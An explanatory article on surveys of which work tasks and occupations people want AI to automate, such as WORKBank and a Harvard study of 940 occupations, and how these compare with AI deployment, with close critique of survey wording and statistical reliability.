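# Which tasks people want automated, and whether AI is deployed there

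## What it means to want a task automated

Automation preferences are people's views on which tasks they would hand to a machine and which they want a human to keep doing. Researchers have surveyed these views for well over fifteen years, first about robots and then about AI, and since 2025 the surveys have covered hundreds of separate tasks across the economy. Over the same period, AI companies and outside researchers have started to publish data on where people use AI. The two kinds of data can be compared to see whether AI is going where people want it, but the comparison is difficult because "people", "want" and "use" can each mean several things. Most of the evidence is American, and some of it comes from AI companies, which have a commercial interest in showing that people like and use their products.

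### From robots to AI

Roboticists have long argued that robots should take the dull, dirty and dangerous jobs, and the literature review *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) still calls this the conventional justification for robots. In 2008 Takayama, Ju and Nass compared the slogan with public opinion in *Beyond Dirty, Dangerous and Dull*. They recruited 250 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each of them 28 occupations from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupation database. Respondents divided the jobs differently from the slogan, favouring robots for those that call for memory, keen perception and service to others, and people for those that call for artistry, evaluation, judgement and diplomacy. Four years later the European Union interviewed 26,751 people face to face in 27 countries for its Eurobarometer survey on robots. The European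 Commission (2012) reported that 70% had a positive view of robots, but 60% wanted them banned from the care of children, elderly people and disabled people. Wachsmuth (2018), in *Robots Like Me*, therefore expected little acceptance of robots in aged care. According to *Attitudinal Change in Elderly Citizens Toward Social Robots*, 69% of the Eurobarometer respondents would have felt uncomfortable letting a robot walk their dog. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, found that comfort with a robot assistant at work fell from about 5.1 in 2012 to 4.2 in 2017, on a scale from 0 to 9.

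As attention shifted to AI, Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked about 100 tasks rather than occupations, from diagnosing flu to breaking up with a romantic partner. Each of their 992 respondents judged one task and chose among four arrangements: the person works alone (scored 1), the person leads and AI assists (2), AI leads and the person assists (3), or AI does everything (4). The second was the most popular, and no task's average score favoured full automation. Only about five people judged each task in each version of the survey, and they agreed little more than they would by chance, so the study is good evidence of the overall pattern but not of preferences about any single task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, ran a more robust survey about household robots, asking 1,461 Americans "what do you want robots to do for you?"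 *BEHAVIOR Robot Suite* (2025) dates the project's first version to 2022. The survey covered about 2,000 activities from time-use surveys and how-to articles, with fifty ratings for each. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked highest and playing games lowest. The team then built a simulator in which robotics researchers can test their systems on 1,000 activities, 909 of them taken from the top of the ranking.

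### Why the unit is the task

It matters to look at tasks rather than whole occupations because a worker may want one part of a job automated and want to keep the rest. O*NET describes each occupation through task statements, each a single sentence naming a piece of the work. The current release of its *Task Statements* file has 18,838. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 923 occupations in a slightly older release, so each occupation has about twenty tasks on average.

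Registered nurses are a good case. Their tasks appear in O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* and, in O*NET's wording, on Cleveland State Community College's *registered nurses* page. Five of them, slightly shortened, are:

- recording patients' medical information and vital signs;
- giving medications and watching for reactions or side effects;
- monitoring patients and reporting changes in their condition;
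- consulting the rest of the healthcare team about a patient's care;
- changing the treatment plan as the patient responds.

A nurse might gladly hand over one task, want help checking another, and refuse to let software near a third because a nurse answers for the outcome. If asked whether AI should do nursing, the same nurse would blend these views in proportions nobody could recover from the answer. Lubars and Tan's medical examples show the same spread within a doctor's work. On their scale from 1 to 4, diagnosing flu averaged 2.4, while explaining a cancer diagnosis and the treatment options to the patient averaged 1.4. Each average comes from only five answers, so the exact figures mean little, but the direction is what one would expect. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), whose WORKBank survey has American workers rate their own tasks, uses the task as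 its unit because tasks within one profession differ widely and depend heavily on context.

The task is still an imperfect unit. Some O*NET statements combine several activities. One pairs giving medications, a physical act at the bedside, with watching for side effects, which partly involves reading data, yet a respondent has to give the pair one score. Tasks also depend on each other. A nurse who takes vital signs in person may notice that the patient is confused or frightened, and a survey that rates only the recording of vital signs will miss that observation. People can also judge the tasks in their own job much better than those in someone else's, so surveys of the general public often ask about whole occupations or broad uses, which gives less detail but lets everyone answer.

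### Worker, patient, taxpayer

People can understand the question "Do you want AI to do this?" in three ways. A worker may consider whether they want help with their own task. A customer or patient considers whether they would accept AI doing the task for them, and a citizen may consider whether society should build AI for it at all.

Suppose a hospital is considering software that listens to conversations at the bedside and writes the medical notes. The nurse may want it, because writing notes takes up time at the end of every shift. Some patients may not, because they dislike having a microphone in the room or worry about where the recording goes, but others would be glad of a nurse who looks at them instead of a screen. A taxpayer who funds the hospital may want to wait, unsure whether the money would do more good paying for another nurse, whether the hospital will use the time saved to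 cut staff, or whether other medical software should be funded first. They can all disagree without any of them having misunderstood anything, and a nurse who pays taxes and sometimes falls ill can hold all three views.

Survey designers have only partly kept these roles apart. The Eurobarometer asked Europeans as citizens which uses of robots to ban, and separately asked them as patients how comfortable they would feel with a robot operating on them. BEHAVIOR-1K asked people about chores in general, many of which they do for themselves without pay, so its results reveal little about chores that people do for a living. Lubars and Tan came closest to testing whether the role changes the answer. Half of their respondents imagined doing the task themselves, and the other half imagined asking someone else to do it. In the second group, people wanted more AI involvement when they had less confidence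 in the human (a correlation of −0.16). In the first group, there was no significant link between people's confidence in their own ability and their wish for AI. Lubars and Tan suggest that people want experts to accept AI's help when the experts are unsure, but may be less willing to accept it themselves. The effect is small and comes from one online sample, but it is a reason to distrust any headline that says "people want AI to do X" without saying whether those people do X, receive it or pay for it.

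### What AI could do, what it does, and what people want

The same care is necessary with the vocabulary for AI's side of the matter. Automation means that AI does a task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Augmentation means that AI helps a person who keeps the responsibility and makes the decisions. If the hospital's software files the notes by itself, that is automation; if it drafts them and the nurse corrects and signs, that is augmentation. (A nurse who signs every draft unread has augmentation on paper and automation in practice.)

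Automation and augmentation overlap, so Shao and colleagues use a five-level Human Agency Scale to distinguish them. At H1 AI handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs a little human input. H3 is an equal partnership. At H4 AI cannot complete the task without human input, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. They classify H1 and H2 as automation and the rest as augmentation. They measure automation desire separately, by asking workers how much they want AI to do a task for them completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"), so a worker can give a low score and still strongly want help.

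Small differences in wording can push people towards one idea or the other. In the 2008 robot survey by Takayama and colleagues, half of the respondents saw a scale with the midpoint "both robots and people", and the other half saw "either robots or people". The first group was more favourable to robots in every analysis. Respondents seem to have pictured robots as colleagues when they read "both" and as replacements when they read "either".

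Capability is how well current AI can do a task, as judged by experts or tests. These judgements go out of date, and one from early 2025 describes systems that much stronger ones have since replaced. What people want automated depends partly on what they think machines can do. Takayama and colleagues asked who would be most capable in each job, and then whom respondents would prefer if robots and people were equally capable. They expected the answers to differ but found no significant difference. In Lubars and Tan's survey, trust in AI's ability was the best predictor of willingness to delegate, with correlations of 0.52 for one's own tasks and 0.59 for tasks given to others. Some of today's reluctance may therefore fade as systems improve, though some probably will not. Respondents rated AI about as able to read a bedtime story to their child (3.2 out of 5) as to schedule an important business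 meeting (3.6), yet they were happy to let AI lead on the meeting and wanted to do most of the story reading themselves.

Exposure is a prediction that AI could do a task or speed it up substantially, whether or not anyone uses it that way. How many tasks count as exposed depends on the forecaster's definition. Ranjit and colleagues count a task as exposed if it falls in the top quarter of an index based on patents, so a fixed share of tasks qualifies regardless of how capable AI is. They also cite an earlier estimate that language models were relevant to most of the tasks in 1.8% of US occupations. The same forecasters' estimate was above 46% when they assumed that companies would build further software around the models.

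Deployment is where AI is built, sold and used. Researchers measure it through adoption rates (the share of people doing a task who use AI for it), usage logs and investment. AI may go unused even for a task that is exposed to it. Software for medical notes may work well, for example, but a hospital may lack the budget for it, or its lawyers may forbid recording patients. Workers may also have to use AI for tasks they would rather do themselves. If the hospital buys the software and makes it compulsory, the usage figures will count a nurse who thinks by writing and would rather keep the notes the same way as one who wanted the software. Both kinds of mismatch may be common. When Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to tasks, 41.0% of the matches fell on tasks that workers had little wish to automate. The ten occupations keenest on automation accounted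 for 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude, though that figure covers only two months and one company's product.

### From a question to a decision

Getting from people's wishes to a decision about AI takes seven steps, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the end.

1. Choose the tasks and the respondents. This settles which of the three questions the survey can answer, since nurses can speak for nurses and cannot speak for the people in the beds.
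2. Ask. The wording has to make clear whether AI would replace the person or help, and whether respondents should assume that it works well.
3. Check the answers against behaviour. People who say they would never let AI do something may already be letting it, and people who say they are keen may not bother when they get the chance.
4. Measure deployment. Adoption surveys, usage logs and investment figures each catch a different part of it, and a tool that many companies fund may have hardly any users.
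5. Compare the two, task by task. For this the survey and the deployment data must describe the same tasks, which is the main reason so many researchers start from O*NET.
6. Combine many people's preferences into one order of priority. This takes an aggregation rule, a method for turning many ratings or rankings into a single one, and somebody has to decide how much the nurse's wish counts against the patient's.
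7. Act on the result, by building a product, funding research, changing what an employer buys or keeping AI out. The makers of BEHAVIOR-1K could go straight from a ranking to a list of activities because their simulator put nobody out of work. A hospital with a budget and a nursing staff has a harder decision to make.

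## Asking workers about the tasks they do themselves

For WORKBank, Shao and colleagues at Stanford collected ratings of 844 tasks from 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations, and had 52 AI experts rate how well AI could do the same tasks. In May 2026, a new test of AI agents called JobBench used WORKBank to choose work that people want to delegate, as Shao and colleagues note on the project's website. Because others now build on the data, it matters how reliable the ratings are.

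### How WORKBank put the question

The team began with the 18,796 task statements in an early 2025 release of O\*NET. They wanted only tasks that might be taken over by an AI agent, meaning software that plans its own steps and uses other programs but cannot move anything in the physical world. They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to judge whether each occupation mainly involves computers and whether a worker could finish each task on one. They also dropped tasks that people do only rarely, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. Filtering with a language model can be unreliable. When Ranjit and colleagues ran a similar filter for their own survey, GPT-4o sometimes excluded nursing and teaching jobs, and they exempted 427 occupations by hand.

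Between January and May 2025, 1,678 people took part: 1,060 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer researchers' surveys; 184 through the freelance marketplace Upwork; and 434 through LinkedIn and flyers. Shao and colleagues then kept only occupations with at least ten participants. The final sample's mix of sectors resembles that of the US workforce, but the participants tend to be younger. They are probably also more at ease with software than their colleagues, since Prolific participants qualified only if they used a computer or mobile device for at least a quarter of their work.

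Each participant first answered five open questions aloud about what they do, which tasks take most of their time, what software they use, how they carry out their three most time-consuming tasks, and how they imagine using AI. They could correct the transcript as they went. The questions were meant to get people thinking about a real working day before they gave any numbers, and participants spoke their answers because speaking is quicker than typing. The survey then showed them tasks from their own occupation, and they skipped the remaining questions about any task they had never done.

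Workers first rated how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do the task completely, and how much they enjoy the task, leaving salary aside. They then rated their desire for automation by supposing that "an AI system can do this task for you completely" and answering "how much do you want it to do it for you?" The options were 1 "not at all", 2 "slightly", 3 "moderately", 4 "a lot" and 5 "entirely".

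Workers then answered some questions about the task itself, such as whether it takes expertise or empathy, followed by the question behind the Human Agency Scale. This time they imagined that AI "were to assist in this task" and judged "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" for them to complete it effectively. The options ran from no collaboration (H1) to essential collaboration (H5). The wording of both questions differs slightly in the survey's appendix.

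The prompts on enjoyment and job loss guard against workers agreeing to automation without thinking about the consequences. They may also steer the answers, because a worker who has just said she enjoys a task may feel bound to say she would keep it. Every worker saw the prompts, so nobody can tell from the data how large this effect is.

### What the workers answered

Workers gave 46.1% of tasks an average rating above 3, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude to automation. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6.2% averaged 2 or less. The highest-rated task was scheduling appointments with clients, to which tax preparers gave the maximum of 5.00. Payroll clerks gave 4.60 to issuing corrections for past errors in pay. Ticket agents did not want AI to trace lost baggage (1.50), and editors did not want it to write their stories (1.60). Editors and graphic designers account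 for eight of the twenty tasks workers least wanted automated, and only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media scored above 3. One art director was happy for AI to make the workflow less tedious but did not want it used for "content creation".

Workers who answered 3 or more could tick reasons for wanting a task automated. The most common, at 69.4%, was that automation would free up time for higher-value work. Repetitiveness and better quality were each at 46.6%, and stress was at 25.5%. *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence*, from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, summarizes this as a wish for automation "primarily for repetitive tasks". The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds, because only those who answered 3 or more saw the list of reasons, so we can't check whether workers who didn't want automation found their tasks any less repetitive. Some of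 the tasks that workers least wanted automated also look fairly repetitive, such as cataloguing books (librarians) and keying information into a computer to create layouts (graphic designers), which both scored 1.67.

WORKBank has better evidence on enjoyment and fear, because everyone who rated a task answered those questions. Workers' desire for automation was lower for tasks they enjoyed more (a rank correlation of −0.28) and where they worried more about losing their job (−0.22). Neither correlation is strong, so most of the variation must come from something else. In the spoken interviews, 28.0% of participants voiced fears or other negative feelings about using AI at work. Of these, 45.0% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable enough, 23.0% feared for their jobs, and 16.3% thought that AI lacked some human quality.

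H3 (equal partnership) was the most common level on the Human Agency Scale in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. AI experts rated the same tasks, and workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of them, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for the remaining quarter. For 16.4% of tasks, the workers' choice was two levels higher. Shao and colleagues conclude that workers generally prefer more human agency than is technically necessary, and expect friction as AI improves.

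### What the two scales measure

A scale from "not at all" to "entirely" has no neutral point. An answer of 2 means the worker slightly wants AI to do the task, and a 3 means they moderately want it. Shao and colleagues treat the middle answer in two ways. Workers who answered 3 were shown the list of reasons for wanting automation, but a task counts as positive only if its average is above 3. If the threshold were just above 2, about 94% of tasks would count as positive, and if it were 4, 7% would. The 46.1% figure is best read as the share of tasks that workers, on average, want automated more than moderately, not the share that a majority of workers would vote to automate.

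Another problem is that workers who don't care whether a task is automated and workers who would resign over it both have to choose the lowest answer, "Not at all", so the average cannot distinguish a lack of interest from opposition. This matters because people may use the survey to decide where AI is unwelcome.

The Human Agency question has a more serious fault. It asks how much collaboration would be *needed*, but Shao and colleagues report the answers as the level that workers *desire*. The two can differ. An accountant may wish that AI would check all the invoices alone and still answer H4, because she has seen it miss a duplicate. Another may think that AI could manage alone but want to stay in charge anyway, and he has no way to say so in his answer. A follow-up question also mixes need with desire. The reasons workers could tick for needing collaboration included a fact about the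 task, that it requires specific knowledge, alongside a reason that is partly a wish, that it involves high-stakes decisions they would like to control.

When workers choose a higher level than the experts, some may want to stay involved and others may think less of AI than the experts do. Only the first group would still object once AI had improved. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) asked workers almost the same question and interpreted their answers as showing how feasible automation seems to them. That interpretation is closer to the question's wording. If it is right, the finding about the 47 occupations is that workers in early 2025 thought an equal partnership would be necessary, a belief about technology that may change quickly. H3 is also the middle of five options, and undecided respondents tend to choose the middle.

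### How far a handful of ratings can be trusted

Few people rated any one task. The original participants gave 7,016 ratings, a little over four per person, or about seven per task in the final data. Some tasks appear to have had fewer, since an average rating of 1.67 is what three or six raters would produce.

The likely error follows from how much raters of the same task disagree. Shao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that splits the variation in automation desire into differences between tasks and differences among people rating the same task, after allowing for age, income, attitudes to AI and other personal traits. The variance among raters of the same task came to 1.254, a standard deviation of about 1.12 points. The standard error is the typical distance between the average from a sample and the average that all the workers in the occupation would give. For a sample of n raters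 it is

√(1.254 / n)

which for eight raters is 0.40. A 95% interval stretches about twice that distance to either side. The table shows what this means for a task that scores 3.3, slightly on the positive side of Shao and colleagues' line.

| Raters | Standard error | 95% interval around an average of 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 | 2.0 to 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.3 to 4.3 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.5 to 4.1 |
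| 20 | 0.25 | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| 80 | 0.13 | 3.1 to 3.5 |

With eight raters, a task would need to average about 3.8 for us to say with the usual confidence that its true average is above 3. If the average across all workers in an occupation were 3.2, about a third of eight-person samples would still average 3 or below. With the same spread, BEHAVIOR-1K's fifty ratings per chore would give an interval of about 0.3 either way. These calculations somewhat understate the uncertainty in WORKBank's averages, because the spread is wider without the adjustment for personal traits, and because the formula assumes a random sample of the occupation, while WORKBank used volunteers from Prolific and Upwork.

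In the model, the variance between tasks was only 0.066. That is a standard deviation of 0.26, which is smaller than the standard error of an eight-rater average. Tasks account for about 5% of the variation that remains after adjusting for personal traits, and the other 95% comes from differences between people rating the same task or inconsistency in their answers. If that is right, real differences between tasks make up only about 30% of the variance in eight-rater averages. Supposing the average task scores about 3, the best guess for the true score of a task that eight people rated 4.0 would then be about 3.3. The adjustment may have gone too far, since pay and attitudes to AI differ between occupations, and removing their effects also removes some of the real difference between tasks. Even so, a few enthusiastic tax preparers are enough to put one of their tasks first, so the order of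 the 844 tasks is clearly unreliable.

Shao and colleagues call the 5% "small-to-moderate" and point out, fairly, that it still shows a real signal. They also repeated the analysis on 238 tasks whose raters agreed unusually well and whose average ratings were far from the overall mean. Among these, tasks account for 40.5% of the variation, and the proportions of tasks in the study's four priority zones barely change. This check is weaker evidence than it seems, because selecting tasks for agreement and extreme averages would raise the percentage even if everyone had answered at random. The proportions can also stay the same while many individual tasks are in the wrong zone.

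Pooled results are much more reliable than scores for single tasks. The 46.1% is based on thousands of ratings, and tasks wrongly scored above 3 partly offset those wrongly scored below it. The low figure for arts and media is also hard to attribute to chance, even though the same few editors and designers rated several tasks each. WORKBank is a good source on which kinds of work people are keener to hand over, but it can't reliably show whether a particular task scores above or below 3.

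Shao and colleagues name several other limitations. O\*NET does not list the new tasks that AI may create, and the survey reached only 104 of the 287 occupations that passed the filter. Workers may not know what AI can do, and some may have hidden their views because they feared surveillance or feared for their jobs. The ratings also date from early 2025. Their age matters more as AI improves, because the most common worry in the interviews was that AI is unreliable.

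### Whether AI is heading for the enjoyable tasks

WORKBank has a single question on enjoyment. Ranjit and colleagues asked 33 questions about what a task means to the person who does it, including whether it feels worthwhile, leaves them free to decide how to do it, helps them build relationships or protects their standing at work. They surveyed 202 American workers on Prolific about 171 tasks from 22 occupations, and at least three participants knew each task well. Tasks exposed to AI, such as an art director's first layouts, scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom, while unexposed tasks, such as counselling students, scored higher for noticing other people's emotions, meeting in person, building relationships and feeling socially connected. Ranjit and colleagues fear mass unemployment less than "mass demoralization", in which people keep their jobs but lose the parts that make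 them worth having.

How convincing this is depends partly on the measure of exposure, which comes from Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*. They gathered 24,758 AI patents filed in the United States between 2015 and 2022. A language model converted each patent's title and abstract, and each O\*NET task, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects have similar lists. They then found the most similar patent for each task, and counted the task as affected by AI if that match was closer than 90% of the matches for other tasks. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) keeps this cut-off, while Ranjit and colleagues use a looser one, the top quarter. Webb's earlier method, described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*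 (2025), matched verb-noun pairs instead, which is more prone to errors when words have two meanings.

Some evidence suggests that the patent method measures something real. When Septiandri and colleagues applied it to robots and software, they found that exposure was associated with falls in employment of 9% and 10% between 1980 and 2010. Adding patents from China, Japan and South Korea hardly changed the scores (a correlation of 0.93). But similar wording is a loose guide to whether a machine can do a job. For machine-tool operators, the closest patent to the task of changing a machine's program was one for recording changes to a computer network in a blockchain. The method also places proofreaders among the twenty least affected occupations, whereas WORKBank's experts most often thought that AI could handle proofreaders' tasks alone. The patents also stop in 2022, before most people had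 used a chatbot. The index is a fair guide to the broad kinds of work that inventors had in mind around 2020, but a poor guide to whether AI can do a particular task now.

To cover more of the economy, Ranjit and colleagues had GPT-4o play a worker in each occupation and answer the survey for 10,131 tasks. On average, its ratings differed from a real worker's by 1.10 points on the five-point scale, only slightly more than the 1.02 points by which workers differed from each other. Adding it as an extra rater raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.634 to 0.742. When they shuffled its ratings across tasks, agreement still rose by 0.079, nearly three quarters of the original gain. Most of the gain therefore came from adding steadier ratings rather than from matching them to the right tasks, though the remainder was statistically significant.

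Rerunning the main comparison with the human ratings alone was more telling. It reproduced six of the seven differences between exposed and unexposed tasks, but not the difference in creativity, which comes first in the study's summary of its results. The finding that exposed tasks are more creative therefore depends on GPT-4o's guesses about what workers would say, while human answers support the findings on happiness and freedom. The differences may also be small, since Ranjit and colleagues counted any difference of at least a tenth of a point.

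GPT-4o's guesses were sometimes wrong. When prompted to answer as a lawyer whether drafting wills and contracts feels pointless, it gave a rating of 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the human average was 1.93. Its response described such documents as essential and as protecting clients' rights, which is true but doesn't show how people feel about writing them. Ranjit and colleagues acknowledge that the model's ratings are more uniform than people's and, in some sectors, more optimistic, which is a problem for a study of which tasks people would gladly give up.

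Even if AI takes on the right tasks, people may not like how it does them, so Ranjit and colleagues asked the workers and 197 developers the same twelve questions about an AI system's character. Workers wanted AI that is straightforward, tolerant, practical and flexible, while developers leaned towards AI that is polite, strict, imaginative and determined. Both groups wanted it to adapt to the individual and show real understanding. They differed most on whether it should be straightforward or polite, by about 1.6 points, and this gap was significant in 16 of 19 sectors.

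There are reasons to be cautious about that gap. The sector figures again come from GPT-4o, this time simulating both workers and developers, although the human ratings show the same main pattern. The question also biases answers against politeness by defining it as being "polite even if that means not being fully honest". The developers were people on Prolific with technical jobs, mostly in software, data and IT, who use AI at least weekly. Few of them are likely to decide how a widely used AI product behaves. It is still useful to know that an engineer checking a fault would prefer a short answer to a polite one.

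### Wanting rid of pointless tasks

Ghia and colleagues used a survey of 202 workers on 171 tasks to examine whether people want AI to do the tasks they find meaningless, which the findings above don't show. Ranjit and colleagues' study has the same numbers of workers and tasks, the same average age and the same shares of men and women. The research teams also overlap, so the two papers are best treated as two analyses of one sample. The sample contains 620 ratings, fewer than four per task on average.

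The measure of pointlessness draws on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them consider useless. Workers rated how far they agreed that a task feels pointless, that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, that it does not contribute to the organisation's goals, that they do it only for bureaucracy or appearances, and that they would be embarrassed to explain it to an outsider. The five answers were correlated closely enough to combine into a single score. Processing loan applications scored high on pointlessness and planning fundraising events scored low. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful and recording vital signs less so.

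The more pointless a task felt, the more workers wanted AI to do it. A one standard deviation rise in pointlessness was associated with a 0.39-point rise in automation desire (95% interval 0.30 to 0.48), measured on the same scale as in WORKBank, and a fall of 0.22 in the amount of human collaboration workers thought necessary. For these tasks, workers preferred AI to be fast, simple and decisive, and cared less about explanations.

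There are two reasons for caution. The same person rated pointlessness and automation desire in the same sitting, so a bad week at work could raise both ratings. Also, the model, as Ghia and colleagues describe it, includes task and occupation as fixed effects, so it compares people who rated the same task. The result is therefore that a worker who finds loan applications more pointless than her colleagues do is also keener to hand them over. It does not show that loan applications rank above other tasks, although the raw pattern points that way. This fits with WORKBank's finding that people doing the same task disagree a lot, and it suggests that letting individuals choose what to delegate may suit them better than a single list for everyone in the occupation.

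Ghia and colleagues sensibly caution that a task that feels pointless may still matter, as compliance paperwork often does, so their result is a reason to have AI do such work reliably rather than to drop it.

WORKBank reports that workers want to be rid of repetitive work, while Ranjit and colleagues report that AI is moving into work that workers enjoy. Both can be true, because the first finding is about what workers want and the second is about which tasks patents target. If they are, AI development is aimed partly at the wrong tasks. The surveys agree on interpersonal work. Ranjit and colleagues find it less exposed to AI, and in WORKBank it distinguishes the tasks at H5, where workers consider human involvement essential.

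Together, these findings don't show that workers oppose automating the tasks AI is best placed to take. The link between exposure and happiness may be slight, and the link between enjoying a task and wanting it automated is weak (−0.28). Workers could enjoy tasks that are exposed to AI and still be quite willing to share them. To test this directly, researchers need to ask the same workers how much they want the same tasks automated, then compare the answers with a measure of what AI can do today.

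## Asking the public which occupations AI may take over

WORKBank could not separate workers who doubted AI's ability from those who would object to it however good it became. The difference matters for planning because better AI would remove a performance objection ("not good enough yet") but not a principled one ("never"). To tell the two objections apart, researchers can see whether people's answers change when they imagine much better AI, ask whether using AI in a role would be wrong whatever the results, or ask what would change their minds.

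In *Performance or Principle*, a Harvard Business School working paper, Friis and Riley (2025) used the first two methods to ask Americans about 940 occupations, nearly all of those O\*NET describes. Respondents answered as members of the public, mostly about jobs they had never done.

### Better, cheaper and still refused

The sample was 2,357 US adults, with quotas to match the census. Each person read O\*NET's title and description for ten randomly chosen occupations and rated all ten, giving 23,570 ratings. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), a university seminar on the paper, includes some of the wording. The first questions began "Given current capabilities" and asked whether AI should assist workers with the job's core tasks or fully automate them. Respondents then imagined that AI could "outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at a much lower cost, and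 answered again.

A majority supported automation in 30.0% of occupations under current AI capabilities, and in 58.3% with the imagined AI. Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, resistance comes from concerns about performance, which fade as AI improves. Their figures support a weaker claim, because of the 70% of occupations without majority support today, only about two in five gained it when AI became better and cheaper. Support may have risen in the others too, but not to a majority.

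To measure principled objections, Friis and Riley wrote a seven-item scale of moral repugnance, the sense that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. One item reads "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines." Another asks whether respondents would feel betrayed if they found out that AI was being used in the job. Scores run from 1 to 7, and 4 is neutral. An occupation counts as morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average lies above 4, as permissible if the whole interval lies below 4, and as ambivalent otherwise. About 12% of occupations came out as repugnant. These are some of the scores from the two ends of the scale:

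| Near the top | Score | Near the bottom | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* lists caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership as the common features of the refused occupations. Athletes don't fit that list well. Cars have been faster than sprinters for over a century, but people watch a race to see what a human body can do. For athletes, and perhaps for clergy, being human is part of doing the job well. Respondents may therefore have found "AI that outperforms people"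 hard to make sense of, in which case their refusal is partly a judgement about performance.

People were much happier with AI as an assistant. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports that 94–96% of respondents endorse it. Since the figures for automation count occupations, this one is probably also the share of occupations where a majority supports AI assistance. If so, at least half of the "repugnant" occupations have majority support for AI help, and the Harvard institute goes too far when it writes that AI faces "complete rejection" in such jobs. For example, someone may be appalled by an AI priest but not mind a priest using AI to plan the rota.

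Even with superior AI, 42% of occupations lacked majority support, but only 12% count as repugnant. Something else must be holding people back in the remaining 30% or so. Some respondents may not have believed in the imagined AI. Others may have been thinking about unemployment, which is an objection to the consequences of AI rather than to its performance or to its use on principle. That objection would get stronger as AI became better and cheaper.

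The imagined scenario also changes quality and cost together, so it is impossible to tell which of them changed people's answers. Everyone answered the present-day question first, which makes the purpose of the second question obvious, and some people may have raised their answer because they thought the researchers expected it. Asking half of the sample only the second question would have tested for this.

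The percentages count occupations, not workers, so biostatisticians count as much as childcare workers. Friis and Riley found that the jobs people resist automating tend to pay more and to employ a disproportionate share of White workers and women. They warn that this resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between the sexes.

### What 25 ratings can show

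Spreading 23,570 ratings over 940 occupations leaves about 25 for each. If half of those 25 people support automating an occupation, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10

and the 95% interval reaches about 20 points either way, from 30% to 70%. At least 18 of the 25 would have to say yes before we could be confident that most Americans agree, and at most 7 before we could be confident that most don't. Any result from 8 to 17 leaves the question open.

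Downes and colleagues quote much narrower intervals from the paper, 27.1% to 33.0% for today's AI and 55.1% to 61.5% for the imagined AI. Those intervals come from treating the 940 occupations as a random sample from a larger pool and assuming that each one is on the correct side of the 50% line. But hardly any occupations lie outside the 940, and the real uncertainty comes from having so few raters per occupation.

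This noise also pulls both headline figures towards 50%. When true support is low in most occupations, more of them cross above 50% by chance than cross below it, and the reverse is true when support is mostly high. If true support varied between occupations with a standard deviation of 15 points, the noise-free figures would be about 26% and 60%, so the real rise may be slightly larger than the reported one. The overall rise is not a sampling accident, since the same people answered both questions. Even if we counted each person's ten answers as one, the margin of error for average support across all occupations would be only 2 points.

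Estimates for groups of occupations are also fairly reliable. Ten related occupations have about 250 ratings in total, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points, and forty have about 1,000, which gives a margin of 3. These margins are small enough to conclude that the public is more protective of care work than of clerical work.

With 25 raters per occupation, most claims about single occupations are unreliable. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes "moral friction zones", where AI is capable but people reject it, as with school psychologists and fraud examiners. It also describes "latent zones", where people would accept AI but it is not yet capable enough, as with cashiers and conveyor operators. Mismatches plausibly exist in both directions, but some of the occupations in either zone are probably there by chance. Fraud examiners may be one of these, since their work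 involves neither caregiving nor religious leadership.

The extremes of the repugnance scale are an exception. Assuming individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.75 points, the margin of error on an occupation's average is about 0.7. Clergy, at 5.91, are then clearly above neutral, but the survey can't show whether they rank above childcare workers, at 5.86. With the same margin, an occupation needs to average about 4.7 to count as repugnant, so one with a true average of 4.3 will usually be classed as "ambivalent" because too few people rated it. More raters would therefore probably raise the share of occupations classed as repugnant above 12%. That share is already far too high to be chance. If the public were exactly neutral about every occupation, about 24 of the 940 would still pass the test by accident, and Friis and Riley found about 113.

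A score for a whole occupation also hides differences between its tasks. In a separate study, Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they use generative AI for, and found that they accepted it for some parts of their jobs but not others. One academic would let AI find the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer accepted AI for infographics but not for pictures of products on sale, because buyers need to trust those pictures.

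### What predicts refusal

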